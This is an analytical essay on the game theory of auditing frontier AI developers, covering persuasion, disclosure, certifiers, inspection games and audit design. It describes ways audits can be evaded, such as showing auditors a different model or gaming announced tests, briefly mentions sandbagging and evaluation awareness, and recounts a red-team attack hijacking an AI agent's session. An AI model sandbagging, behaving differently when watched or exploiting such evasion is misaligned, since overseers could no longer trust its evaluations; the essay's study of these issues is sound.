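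Whether a developer gains from giving an auditor access depends on how much the audience already trusts the developer. Access raises a distrusted developer's chance of approval from zero to 80 per cent but lowers a trusted developer's from 100 to 95 per cent, so the trusted developer would prefer not to be audited. The audience gains in both cases, by 0.80 when it distrusts the developer and by 0.45 when it trusts the developer.

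Who chooses the test matters even more. When the developer chooses it, the distrustful audience approves 89 per cent of the time but is no better off than if it had refused everything, because its losses from unsafe models exactly cancel its gains from safe ones. The developer therefore keeps the whole benefit of the audit. In practice, developers usually have at least some control over the test.

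The example also suggests how much access a developer would volunteer. Suppose the audit never raises false alarms and deeper access raises the share of unsafe models it catches. If the audit catches fewer than five in nine unsafe models, the distrustful audience never approves. At five in nine, the chance of approval jumps to 89 per cent, then falls to 82 per cent if the audit catches nine in ten and 80 per cent if it catches them all. A distrusted developer would therefore want only enough access for the audit to catch five in nine. The audience benefits from deeper access, as its payoff rises from 0 at five in nine to 0.62 at nine in ten.

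### How far the persuasion result carries over

The developer in the example doesn't care whether an approved model is safe, but a real developer may face lawsuits or a recall if it isn't. If getting an unsafe model approved would cost the developer more than it brings in, the developer wants the auditor to have full access too, whatever the audience believed at the start. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar threshold for a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of what is best for society and a fixed extreme. If what is best for society gets more than half the weight, the lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything. If it gets less, the lobbyist commissions no study. On this theory a slanted study wouldn't be worth paying for, so Kamenica and Gentzkow suspect that real ones work because the intended audience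 is not fully rational or because the lobbyist can distort the results afterwards.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the audience knows which test the developer ran and that the developer can't hide the result. These assumptions fit drug trials fairly well, since companies have to register them in advance, but they fit AI poorly because system cards often leave readers unsure on both points.

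*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) shows that secrecy need not make a developer less persuasive, although it might be expected to arouse suspicion. In the paper's model, the sender of the evidence runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes, and the audience doesn't know how many tests there were. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will adopt it only if at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. With a single public test, the seller would choose one that passes every good product and a third of bad ones.

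Suppose instead that the seller tests in private and, after each test, has a 50% chance of being able to run another. The buyer expects the seller to cherry-pick results, so it demands stronger evidence. The seller switches to a stricter test that passes only a fifth of bad products, repeats it as often as it can, and shows the buyer one pass if it gets any. Over all the attempts, a bad product still has a one-in-three chance of passing at least once, so the seller does exactly as well as before.

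This result requires that the seller can always run at least one test, that it can't fake a result, and that the buyer has a response, such as refusal, that is no better for the seller than any outcome of the original scheme. An external auditor could help meet the second requirement by confirming that results are genuine. But an auditor who only confirms the results the developer chooses to show may give the developer what it needs to keep the whole surplus.

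An audience does better with its own source of evidence. In the earlier example of a distrustful audience and the developer's best test, adding an independent test that catches half of unsafe models without false alarms raises the audience's payoff from 0 to 0.40 if the developer doesn't know about it. If the developer does know, it can loosen its own test to pass eight in nine unsafe models instead of four in nine. Together, the two tests then let through as many unsafe models as the developer's original test did alone, and the payoff falls back to 0. The developer can't do this with an independent test that catches nine in ten unsafe models, because that test alone guarantees the audience a payoff of 0.62.

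A weak independent test may not stay secret either. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender who doesn't know what its audience has learned elsewhere. Each round, the sender sees only the true state and the audience's decision. The paper gives a learning method and compares it with a sender who knew everything from the start. The method's total loss relative to that sender grows roughly as T to the power of ¾ over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The method relies on the outside source staying the same, which is a reason for independent auditors to change their tests.

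All of these theories assume an audience that understands "how information is generated" (Kamenica, 2019). Many members of the public do not, and an audience that overestimates the audit can end up with less than 0, which never happens to the rational audience in the table.

An audience could protect itself by promising in advance to refuse any model whose audit leaves room for doubt. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if both sides can bind themselves, this threat forces the sender to reveal everything. In the example, that would raise the distrustful audience's payoff from 0 to 0.80. The promise is hard to keep, though, because an audience that was 95 per cent sure after reading the report would give up an average of 0.50 by refusing. A law or a fixed licensing standard could make the audience keep its promise, but a customer who badly wants the product would probably break it.

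### Refusal as bad news

So far the developer has decided what evidence to create, but often it already knows something about its model and only has to decide whether to disclose it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a seller in this position ends up revealing everything. His example is a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

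Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result in a few lines. Let q be the quality of the product and R the seller's report, and suppose the buyer's offer depends on the quality expected after the report, E[q | R]. The seller could always reveal q exactly, so a vaguer report is worth making only if

E[q | R] ≥ q.

But E[q | R] and q have the same average across all possible products. Since E[q | R] is never below q, the two must be equal, so no seller gains by being vague.

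In a simple example, AI models vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and customers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If every developer refused to admit auditors, customers would pay 50 for each model, and any developer with a better one would gain by opening up. The remaining models would then average 25, so developers above 25 would open up too, and so on until only the worst held out. Economists call this process unravelling, and it seems to fit access well. Developers with better models gain at the expense of those with worse ones. Customers pay what a model is worth on average either way, so they gain only if the information steers them away from a bad purchase.

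Most auditors still had only black-box access at the end of 2025, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. If all of them held, no law would have to require deeper access.

An obvious possible reason for refusing an audit is to protect trade secrets. Suppose one developer in ten can't admit auditors, whether its model is good or bad, because they would see a valuable training method, and customers can't tell which developers these are. Refusal is then no longer proof of a bad model. In the same constructed market, customers would pay 24 for a model whose developer refuses, and every developer with a model worth less than 24 would refuse and cite trade secrets. A few genuine refusals can therefore hide many more bad models. If half of all developers had a genuine reason, the figure would rise from 24 to 41.

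A developer that could give auditors deeper access may still find it too expensive. Grossman accepts that his argument fails when it costs too much to communicate or verify the facts. If access costs every developer 20 in staff time and leaked know-how, those with models worth less than 40 refuse, and if it costs 50, all of them refuse. Arrangements that let auditors work without carrying secrets away would make access cheaper and cost a less believable excuse for refusing, so they would put pressure even on developers who never agree to use them.

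Unravelling also requires buyers to notice when a seller holds something back. Milgrom admits that this is an extreme assumption, since buyers must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can often find out whether a developer let an auditor in, but they can't easily find out which internal tests it withheld from the auditor. The pressure to disclose may therefore push developers more strongly to accept an audit than to show the auditor more, and a developer could respond by granting access that looks deeper than it is.

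Auditors also have limited time. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of evidence, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the k most favourable. A rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, but doesn't learn what they are. An auditor with a week and 10,000 pages of records is in a similar position if the developer chooses which pages it reads. It would learn more by choosing the same number of pages itself.

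Finally, Grossman and Milgrom assume that the seller knows its own product. But a developer that says nothing about a flaw may not have looked for it.

When disclosure is too costly, Grossman suggests a warranty instead. A developer could promise to compensate the audience for any harm, and in the approval example a payment of 9 would be enough. The promise costs nothing to a developer that knows its model is safe, while a developer with an unsafe model would pay 9 for an approval worth much less. The audience could then rely on the warranty without seeing inside the model. This could work for routine failures, but it works badly for catastrophes, where the damage may exceed everything the developer owns and a court may struggle to establish that the model caused it.

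### A certifier with its own interests

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) treats the auditor as a business rather than a neutral instrument. In the model, a single certifier can discover the quality of any product. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and sellers then decide whether to hire it. Lizzeri finds that in many cases the certifier reveals only the minimum buyers need to trade sensibly and keeps a large share of the gains.

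A constructed example shows how this can happen. Buyers value four equally common kinds of product at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The certifier charges 1.49, inspects each product thoroughly, and publishes only the word "certified", whatever it finds. Buyers assume that a product without the label is worth 1. Certified products sell for their average value of 2.50, which leaves each seller with 1.01 after the fee. Every seller therefore pays, including the one with the best product, who would much prefer a certifier that published grades. Buyers learn nothing from the label. If some products were harmful, the certifier would have to turn those away, but would still have no reason to distinguish the excellent from the barely acceptable.

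Deeper access would change nothing for these buyers, because the certifier already knows everything. In Lizzeri's analysis, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, since a rival could attract the best sellers by publishing more.

AI auditing partly fits Lizzeri's theory. Only a few private auditors work on frontier models, so competition is weak, and a statement that a model "underwent external testing" closely resembles the empty label. But government institutes don't depend on fees from developers, and some auditors want to publish for reasons other than profit. A certifier in the theory also sets its own rule for publication, whereas an AI auditor may have to negotiate it with the developer.

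### When an overseer knows too much

Better information can also weaken an overseer's threats. In *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), Jacques Crémer considers an employer who can learn why a worker performed badly. An employer who sees only results will dismiss a worker after a failure, because failure suggests a lack of ability. An employer who knows that the worker is able will want to keep them even after a failure, and the able worker, foreseeing this, makes less effort.

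The same thing could happen to a regulator that licenses AI developers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of developers are competent. A competent developer has a serious incident in 10 per cent of years if it takes care and 50 per cent if it doesn't. An incompetent one has an incident in 90 per cent of years either way. Taking care costs 5 a year and the licence is worth 20.

If an incident occurs in a developer's first year, a regulator without access will put the chance that the developer is competent at only 10 per cent, and will prefer to give the licence to a newcomer with a 50 per cent chance. Care therefore saves a competent developer 8 on average, because it cuts the risk of losing 20 by 40 percentage points, and this is more than care costs. If an audit reveals competence, the regulator will no longer want to replace a competent developer after an incident. The developer then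 has nothing to gain from care, and its incidents become five times as likely. The audit also lets the regulator remove incompetent developers sooner, including those that were lucky enough to avoid an incident, but this may not make up for the extra incidents.

The problem arises because the regulator can't bind itself. When an overseer can commit to a contract, more informative evidence makes it cheaper to give the other side an incentive to behave well, according to *Blackwell's informativeness theorem*. A fixed legal penalty for incidents would restore the developer's reason to take care, as long as the regulator couldn't waive it.

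What the auditor learns also matters. Crémer's employer learns about the worker's ability, which gives it a reason to excuse failure. An AI auditor who reads the developer's logs and talks to its engineers may learn how much care the developer took, and a regulator with that information can punish carelessness directly. Crémer's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about audits that give a general verdict on whether a developer is responsible than about audits that check its precautions.

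### Pointing the audit at the conflict of interest

An auditor can't examine everything, so it has to choose what to look at. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses this choice for algorithms that score people, such as loan applicants. A lender builds a complex scoring formula. A regulator, whose aims differ somewhat from the lender's, can't take in the whole formula and sees only a simple summary based on a few variables. The regulator can tell the lender what the summary must look like, and the lender chooses everything else.

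A natural approach is to pick the summary that captures as much of the formula as possible. If f(x) is the lender's preferred score for a person with characteristics x, this means choosing a small set of variables S, with weights β, to minimise the average of

(f(x) − β·x_S)²

where x_S stands for the person's values on the chosen variables. Many standard tools for explaining algorithms work in roughly this spirit. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator generally does better by minimising the average of

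(f(x) − g(x) − β·x_S)²

where g(x) is the score that the regulator would prefer. The second summary describes the gap between what the two sides want, and ignores whatever they agree on.

In one of their examples, a manager scores job applicants by whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CV. Degrees vary more among the applicants, so a general summary of the scoring describes how the manager uses degrees. If the company agrees with the manager about degrees but disagrees about gaps, which are related to gender, the summary doesn't show the company how the manager uses gaps, even though it explains much of the scoring.

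Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each. An unregulated lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Regulation based on the general summary cut the gap to 0.9 points, and regulation based on the targeted one cut it to nearly zero. Forcing the lender to use a formula simple enough to understand completely only cut the gap to about 3.5 points, and made the lender's predictions considerably worse. The lender and the regulator both did best with a complex formula and a targeted summary.

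Complete transparency is therefore not always the best choice. In the theory, a complex formula with a summary is better than a simple formula whenever the disagreement between the two sides is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal formula. A simple formula can be better if the disagreement is large or hard to describe.

In a draft from July 2021, Blattner and colleagues also considered a regulator that skips the audit and punishes bad outcomes. This makes even a well-meaning lender too cautious, because it may be punished for a recession it didn't cause. An audit lets the regulator distinguish bad intentions from bad luck, so an honest lender gains from it too. The draft also shows that a targeted audit can achieve the regulator's ideal outcome if it can measure at least as many things as the regulator and lender disagree about.

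Frontier AI fits one of the theory's main assumptions well, since nobody can take in a whole language model and auditors have to work from partial descriptions. It only partly fits another, that the regulator knows where its interests and the lender's diverge. An AI auditor can sometimes work this out. For example, if a high score on a hacking test would delay a release, the developer has a reason not to try very hard to bring out that skill. The auditor should then concentrate on those tests and ask for the developer's own results on them before asking for a general look at the model's activations.

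Other conflicts are harder to identify in advance. An AI model might have picked up an aim that neither the developer nor the auditor suspects, and nobody can target an audit at a conflict they haven't thought of. A broad search may be the only option there, despite its false alarms. The lender in the theory also obeys the rule about the summary and doesn't try to fool the tool that produces it.

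## What changes when the developer can prepare for the audit?

A developer that expects an audit can change its behaviour. It may take more care, which is what the audience wants. But it may instead take care only where it expects the auditor to look, or show the auditor a safer model than the one its customers use. The experiments on hidden flaws measured how often auditors found a flaw that was already there, not how often a developer would risk one if it knew what the auditors could see.

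Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting obligations that they would gain by breaking. Early work in the 1960s was about arms control, and later work applied the idea to taxes, pollution and fare evasion.

### Better detection, fewer audits

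The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has promised to run an expensive safety test before each release. Skipping the test saves the developer 10. If the auditor finds out, the developer keeps that saving but pays a fine of 100. An audit costs the auditor 1, and catching a violation is worth 20 to the auditor. Neither side knows in advance what the other will do about a particular release.

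No predictable plan works for either side. If the auditor never audited, the developer would skip every test. The auditor would then want to audit every release, but the developer would respond by running every test, and the auditor would be wasting its money. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, explain that such a game reaches equilibrium only when both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

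Let a be the share of releases that the auditor audits, v the share for which the developer skips the test, and d the chance that an audit detects a skipped test. Skipping saves 10 and brings an average fine of 100 × a × d, so the developer is indifferent when

10 − 100ad = 0, which gives a = 0.1/d.

An audit brings the auditor 20 × v × d on average and costs 1, so the auditor is indifferent when

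20vd − 1 = 0, which gives v = 0.05/d.

Suppose deeper access raises d from 0.25 to 0.5.

| | Shallow access (d = 0.25) | Deeper access (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Releases audited | 40% | 20% |
| Releases with a skipped test | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that a given violation is caught | 10% | 10% |
| Releases with an undetected violation | 18% | 9% |
| Releases in which the auditor catches a violation | 2% | 1% |
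| Developer's average payoff | 0 | 0 |
| Auditor's average payoff | 0 | 0 |

The audience gets the whole benefit, because violations halve while the developer's and auditor's payoffs stay the same. The developer's payoff equals what it would get from running every test. The auditor spends less on audits but catches half as many violations, so anyone who judged it by its catches would think it had become half as effective.

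Doubling the fine to 200 would halve the number of audits. It would leave the number of violations unchanged, because the formula for v doesn't contain the fine. Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute this result to Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to crime. In their own version, larger fines do reduce violations because the inspector keeps the fine. Doubling the chance of detection halves the rates of both audits and violations in either version.

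Cheaper access would also reduce violations, which would halve again if a ready-made interface cut the cost of an audit from 1 to 0.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) reports a similar result, also purely theoretical, for a game in which ordinary users check whether a company protects their data as well as it promised. The company would prefer to protect the data less because that would make its algorithm more accurate. When information costs the users less, they judge more confidently and the company strays less from its promise.

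Audits deter the developer from skipping tests only if the auditor's access is good enough, though. If d is below 0.1, the average fine is less than the 10 that the developer saves, even if the auditor audits every release. The earlier black-box auditor, with about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a model's rare harmful answer, would be roughly in this range. At d = 0.08, the developer skips every test and still gains 2 on average. A developer in this range loses when the auditor gets deeper access, so it has a reason to resist.

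False alarms also weaken the effect of deeper access. If an audit wrongly flags a share f of compliant releases, and the developer pays the fine for those too, skipping a test adds only 100 × a × (d − f) to its average fines. An audit that detects half of violations but also flags a quarter of compliant releases therefore deters no better than the shallow audit. The auditor would have to go back to auditing 40 per cent of releases, and a developer that always ran its tests would lose an average of 10 per release in undeserved fines.

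### An auditor that can commit itself

Now suppose that the auditor commits to auditing 30 per cent of releases, picked at random, and the developer knows this. With d = 0.25, a violation has a 7.5 per cent chance of being caught. The average fine is 7.5, less than the 10 that the developer saves, so it skips every test. With d = 0.5, the average fine is 15, so the developer runs every test. The same change in access that halved violations in the previous example now eliminates them.

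The developer loses the 2.5 per release it was making from violations. The auditor also loses, because it used to earn 1.2 per release after costs from catching violations, and now it spends 0.3 and catches none. An auditor paid only for catching violations would soon want to stop auditing, and the developer would then start skipping tests again. So somebody has to pay the auditor for audits that find nothing, or a law has to require them.

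Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this kind of public commitment "leadership". Von Stengel shows that in a game with several rounds, an inspector who commits to the same random schedule it would have followed anyway does better, because the other side now obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. In the invented example, when d = 0.25, an auditor without commitment audits 40 per cent of releases and the developer skips a fifth of its tests. If the auditor could commit to auditing slightly more than 40 per cent, the developer would skip none.

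Von Stengel's formulas also show how to spread a few audits over a longer period. Suppose an auditor can run only one audit during the next three releases and always detects a violation when it audits. The developer wants to skip one test, and it gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught. If the auditor can't commit to a strategy in advance, it should audit the first release with probability 1/4. If it doesn't audit the first, it should audit the second with probability 1/3, and if it audits neither, it should audit the third. The developer then gains 0.5 on average whichever release it chooses, half its gain with no auditor.

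Much of the auditor's influence in this game comes from still having an audit to use. Once the developer has seen the audit, it can safely skip the next test. Under a contract that provides for one audit on a known date, the developer can safely skip tests from the following day.

### When the developer knows where the auditor will look

Announcing how often audits will happen is different from announcing which releases they will cover. If the developer knew which 30 per cent of releases the auditor had picked, it would run the test for those and skip the rest, however good the auditor's access was.

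Practice on advance notice varies. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues write in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that regulators currently have to notify a company before auditing it. But Lin, Ding and colleagues describe in *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) unannounced inspections by French and other European data protection authorities. An auditor can hardly surprise a developer with an audit before release, since the developer sets the release date and has to provide the model, but the auditor can still keep secret what it will test.

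Even a partial view of the plan can change what a developer does. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies audits that use records about real people, such as the decisions of a program that screens applicants. To protect those people, a trusted service releases only statistics, such as how often the program wrongly flags members of each group, and adds random noise to them. This technique, called differential privacy, limits the overall precision of the statistics, so a more precise figure for one group means a less precise one for another. The auditor also has too few staff to follow up every figure. It announces how it will divide the available precision and staff time, and the developer then decides where to reduce harm.

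Let sⱼ be a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the auditor watches group j, hⱼ the harm that remains there, and wⱼ how much that harm matters to society. The developer minimises

Σ sⱼhⱼ + the cost of reducing harm,

while the auditor wants to minimise

Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)hⱼ.

The developer therefore works hardest on the groups that the auditor monitors most closely, and the harm that the auditor monitors least counts most in the auditor's measure.

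In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, harm starts at 1.00 in each of three groups, and harm in the first group is weighted three times as heavily as in the others. If the auditor divides its resources equally, the developer reduces harm to 0.84 in every group. If the auditor gives the first group 60 per cent of its staff time and 80 per cent of the available precision, harm falls to 0.69 there but only to 0.95 in the other two, which are worse off than under the equal plan. The auditor's measure improves by about 17 per cent, but unweighted total harm is slightly higher than under the equal plan (2.59 instead of 2.51).

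The developer's response makes the auditor's measure worse overall in some cases but not others. Burnat and Davidson prove that, in a symmetric case with two statistics, the measure is worse than it would be if the developer divided its effort equally, as long as the harm the auditor would miss matters at least as much in the less visible group. They also show that auditing each area in proportion to its initial harm isn't always best. If two harms are equally large but one is harder to measure, the auditor can do better by shifting precision towards the harder one.

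The proposed remedy, Strategic Private Audit Design, improves the plan step by step. The auditor starts with any plan, calculates how the developer would respond, and finds the small change that would most improve its measure after the developer had responded again. It makes that change and repeats the process. In simulations, the resulting plans beat an equal division by 5 to 14 per cent when all harms mattered equally and by 20 to 44 per cent when they didn't. In the second case, they also beat plans based only on each harm's importance by 13 to 20 per cent. Under the tightest privacy limit, all the plans did about equally well.

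The procedure requires an estimate of what it costs the developer to reduce each harm, which an auditor would usually have to get from the developer. It also assumes that the developer sees the plan and can't tamper with the statistics. Nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way, but the incentive exists in frontier AI. If an agreement lists the three dangers an auditor will test for, the developer has less reason to work on a fourth.

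### Announcing how much auditing there will be

Lin and colleagues compare secret and announced plans for auditing whether developers meet their duty to delete personal data. Under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their data. Deleting the stored records doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch, but thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the developer is tempted to do it incompletely.

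In the game, the developer chooses how much influence to leave in the model, x, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run, m. The developer fails the audit if it fails any test. In the main version of the game, the chance of this is

1 − e^(−mx),

so both more tests and worse unlearning make failure more likely. A developer that fails pays a fine p and has to do the unlearning properly. Each test costs the auditor c.

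If the auditor keeps m secret, its choice can't influence the developer, who never sees it. The auditor can therefore do no better than maximise the fines it expects minus the cost of the tests, which gives

m = (1/x) × ln(px/c)

whenever px is greater than c. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1, the auditor runs about seven tests if x is 0.1, and has a 50 per cent chance of catching the developer. If x is 0.5, it runs fewer than five and has a 90 per cent chance. Bad unlearning is easy to detect, so beyond a certain point the auditor responds to worse behaviour with fewer tests. When fines are high and many people ask for deletion, the developer unlearns less thoroughly, and the best number of tests can fall as requests rise. Lin and colleagues point out that China has high fines and introduced rules in 2025 that call for less frequent audits. This fits their theory, but the government may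 have had other reasons.

If the auditor instead announces m in advance, it can take the developer's reaction into account. Lin and colleagues prove that this always raises the auditor's payoff, which they define as a mixture of money and compliance. But an auditor that gives enough weight to money will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret. The developer will then unlearn less thoroughly, which hurts the people who asked for deletion. Those people benefit if the auditor gives more weight to compliance, because it will announce more tests and the developer will unlearn more thoroughly.

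In simulations based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, both the auditor and the developer did better with announced audits than with secret ones. Announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent and the developer's by up to 75 per cent, compared with audits in which the auditor ignored the developer's reactions. These percentages depend on the weights that Lin and colleagues chose, so they are a poor guide to how large the gains would be in practice. The auditor announces only the number of tests, so the result is not evidence that it should reveal what the tests are.

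### When the auditor sees a different model

In all of these games, the auditor examines the real product. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) argues that auditors can't take this for granted, because a company that profits from its model has a stake in the result. It gives the example of the diesel scandal, in which a carmaker fitted its cars with a mechanism that lowered emissions when it detected a test. Unlike evaluation awareness, this kind of deception is the developer's own doing.

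Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two discrepancies in audits of online platforms, both involving Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data that the company had supplied for a research project. In the other, critics later reported that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effects. Both cases gave the researchers reason to doubt that they were studying the normal product, though neither by itself shows an intention to deceive.

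This problem weakens one of Cen and Alur's arguments for black-box access. They write that human recruiters could pretend to judge applicants more fairly during an audit than they normally do, whereas the answers an AI system gives in an audit are sure to match its behaviour in practice. This is true only if the audited system is the one in use. When a developer runs the model on its own servers, a black-box auditor can't see which model is answering.

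White-box access doesn't solve the problem by itself, since an auditor can study every weight of a model that no customer uses. In the earlier example, the auditor committed to auditing 30 per cent of releases with d = 0.5. If a developer that had skipped the test could get the auditor to examine a properly tested version four times in ten, the chance that an audit detects the skipped test would fall to 0.3. The average fine would fall to 9, which is less than the 10 that the developer saves by skipping. The developer would go back to skipping every test, and the audience would lose everything it had gained from deeper access.

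Honest developers would also lose, because their customers couldn't tell whether a good result applied to the product they were buying. A reliable check that the audited model is the deployed one helps honest developers and the audience, but hurts developers with something to hide.

The company may also replace its model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the new model must give the same answers to the questions the auditor asked. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses and wants to limit how unfair any replacement could be. Godinot and colleagues prove that if models of that type can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random, because the answers to some questions don't restrict the answers to others. If the auditor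 has asked 1,000 questions out of a million, the replacement has to match those 1,000 answers but can differ on the remaining 999,000.

The proof applies to systems that give yes-or-no answers. In experiments with several standard types of model, the more flexible ones were harder to audit robustly. Large language models are far more flexible than those, which suggests that repeating the same questions after release would be a weak check. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

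Le Merrer and Tredan agree that auditors need to know more, but warn that each additional fact auditors rely on gives the developer another opportunity to mislead them. An auditor that designs its tests around the developer's description of the model is worse off if that description is false. They recommend that auditors assume as little as they can and have a way to verify what developers disclose, such as a legal power to obtain data from the developer's servers. Outside-the-box access, which many auditors want for its own sake, would then also let them trust what they learn through the other kinds of access.

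### What the auditor knows beforehand

An auditor with some idea of what honest answers would look like can also treat a company's answers as suspicious if they differ too much. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analyse this approach for fairness audits, in the worst case where the company can recognise every audit question and sees them all before it answers.

If the company knows what the auditor expects, the check gives no protection, because the company can choose answers that look both fair and plausible. This makes a public dataset a poor basis for the check. A private one is better because a company that alters its answers to look fair will often get some of them wrong, and the auditor can count the errors.

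The researchers simulated dishonest companies whose models used US census data to predict whether people had jobs, or described photographs of celebrities. These companies could typically hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 examples with known answers. When the task was recognising smiles, the unfairness a company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of examples grew. In the other three cases, the company could always hide some. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and extra ones stand out. On harder tasks, even an honest model is often wrong, so the auditor can't tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

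The method also fails if the correct answers favour neither group. Altering an unfair model's answers to look fair then makes them more accurate, so auditors can't detect the alteration from the number of errors.

Nobody has the correct answers to questions such as how good a frontier model should be at hacking. An auditor might compare the model's score with those of earlier versions or similar models. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the auditor's expectations are accurate enough never to make an honest company look suspicious. That assumption can be badly wrong, as the audit team's expectations were in the sandbagging game.

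Some checks are more direct. Cryptographic techniques can prove that the answers in an audit came from a particular model, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that these techniques require the company's cooperation, are technically restrictive and have not yet been adopted. Goyal, Cen and Ho found that the raw scores behind a model's answers can also help detect substituted responses. After release, the auditor can send questions one at a time through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the audit. Language models vary their wording, so the answers won't match exactly, and the auditor has to compare how often certain kinds of answer appear.

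Even if the auditor tests the same weights that customers use, customers may still get a different product. The auditor also needs to know which filters, standing instructions and settings customers get, and what the developer changes later.

### What to announce and what to keep back

The arguments for announcing audits and for surprise are compatible because they apply to different information. A developer should know the rules, the penalties and how often to expect an audit, since a risk it doesn't know about can't deter it, but it should not know what the auditor will look at.

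| Information | Should the auditor have it? | Should the developer have it before the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, penalties and frequency of audits | Yes | Yes |
| Which releases, records and tests the auditor has picked | Yes | No |
| The auditor's private data and expectations | Yes | No, nor afterwards if the auditor will use them again |
| Which model, filters and settings customers get, and later changes | Yes | It already does |
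| What each precaution costs the developer | Yes, where the auditor can verify it | It already does |

To work out how often to audit in the inspection game, the auditor needs to know how much a developer saves by breaking a rule (last row). If the saving were 20 instead of 10, auditing 30 per cent of releases with d = 0.5 would no longer deter anyone.

Deeper access can make the auditor's plan harder to keep secret. A developer that hosts the model can usually see every question the auditor sends, so the test questions may leak. An auditor working inside the company also reveals an interest in a particular log by asking an engineer for it. The auditor can limit this by requesting far more records than there is time to read and, after the developer has handed them over, choosing at random which ones to examine.

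## What does the developer gain from letting auditors in?

In the inspection game, deeper access left the developer no better off. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders study their defences when no law required it, so they must expect a benefit that the game leaves out. A developer can learn about its flaws, win trust, protect itself in court and in politics, and help to set its industry's standards. The public usually benefits when a developer fixes a flaw, but whether it benefits from the developer's other gains depends on how good the audit was.

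### Finding out where the flaw is

A failed black-box test shows that something is wrong, but the developer can't fix it without knowing which part failed. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three defences: the model's own refusal, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Each stops 90 per cent of attempts, independently of the others, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If one filter fails completely, one in 100 succeeds. An auditor who tries the finished product 100 times still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no success, and a success wouldn't show which defence had broken. If the developer lets the auditor test each defence with the other two switched off, a few attempts are enough to identify the broken filter, because every request gets past it.

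The UK AI Security Institute had this kind of access in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May, it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off particular defences during the tests. The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to the rest by retraining its filters.

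CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, had a comparable success that summer, but it is weaker evidence for deep access. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. Early access helped the team understand how the system fitted together, and the team later attacked the released product. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but it then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It credits the team's skills in both cybersecurity and machine learning, and mentions no access to weights or activations.

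A developer already has white-box access to its own model, so its engineers can look for the cause of a black-box finding themselves, as O'Neil thinks they should. Giving an auditor deeper access improves the diagnosis only if the auditor has something the engineers lack, such as specialist knowledge, time or a readiness to doubt the company's assumptions. Brundage and colleagues point out that close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts, and that safety staff can come under pressure to sign off in time for a launch.

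Auditors can also find flaws in the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with them instead. Their advice, which they could not have given with access to the model alone, changed the final procedure.

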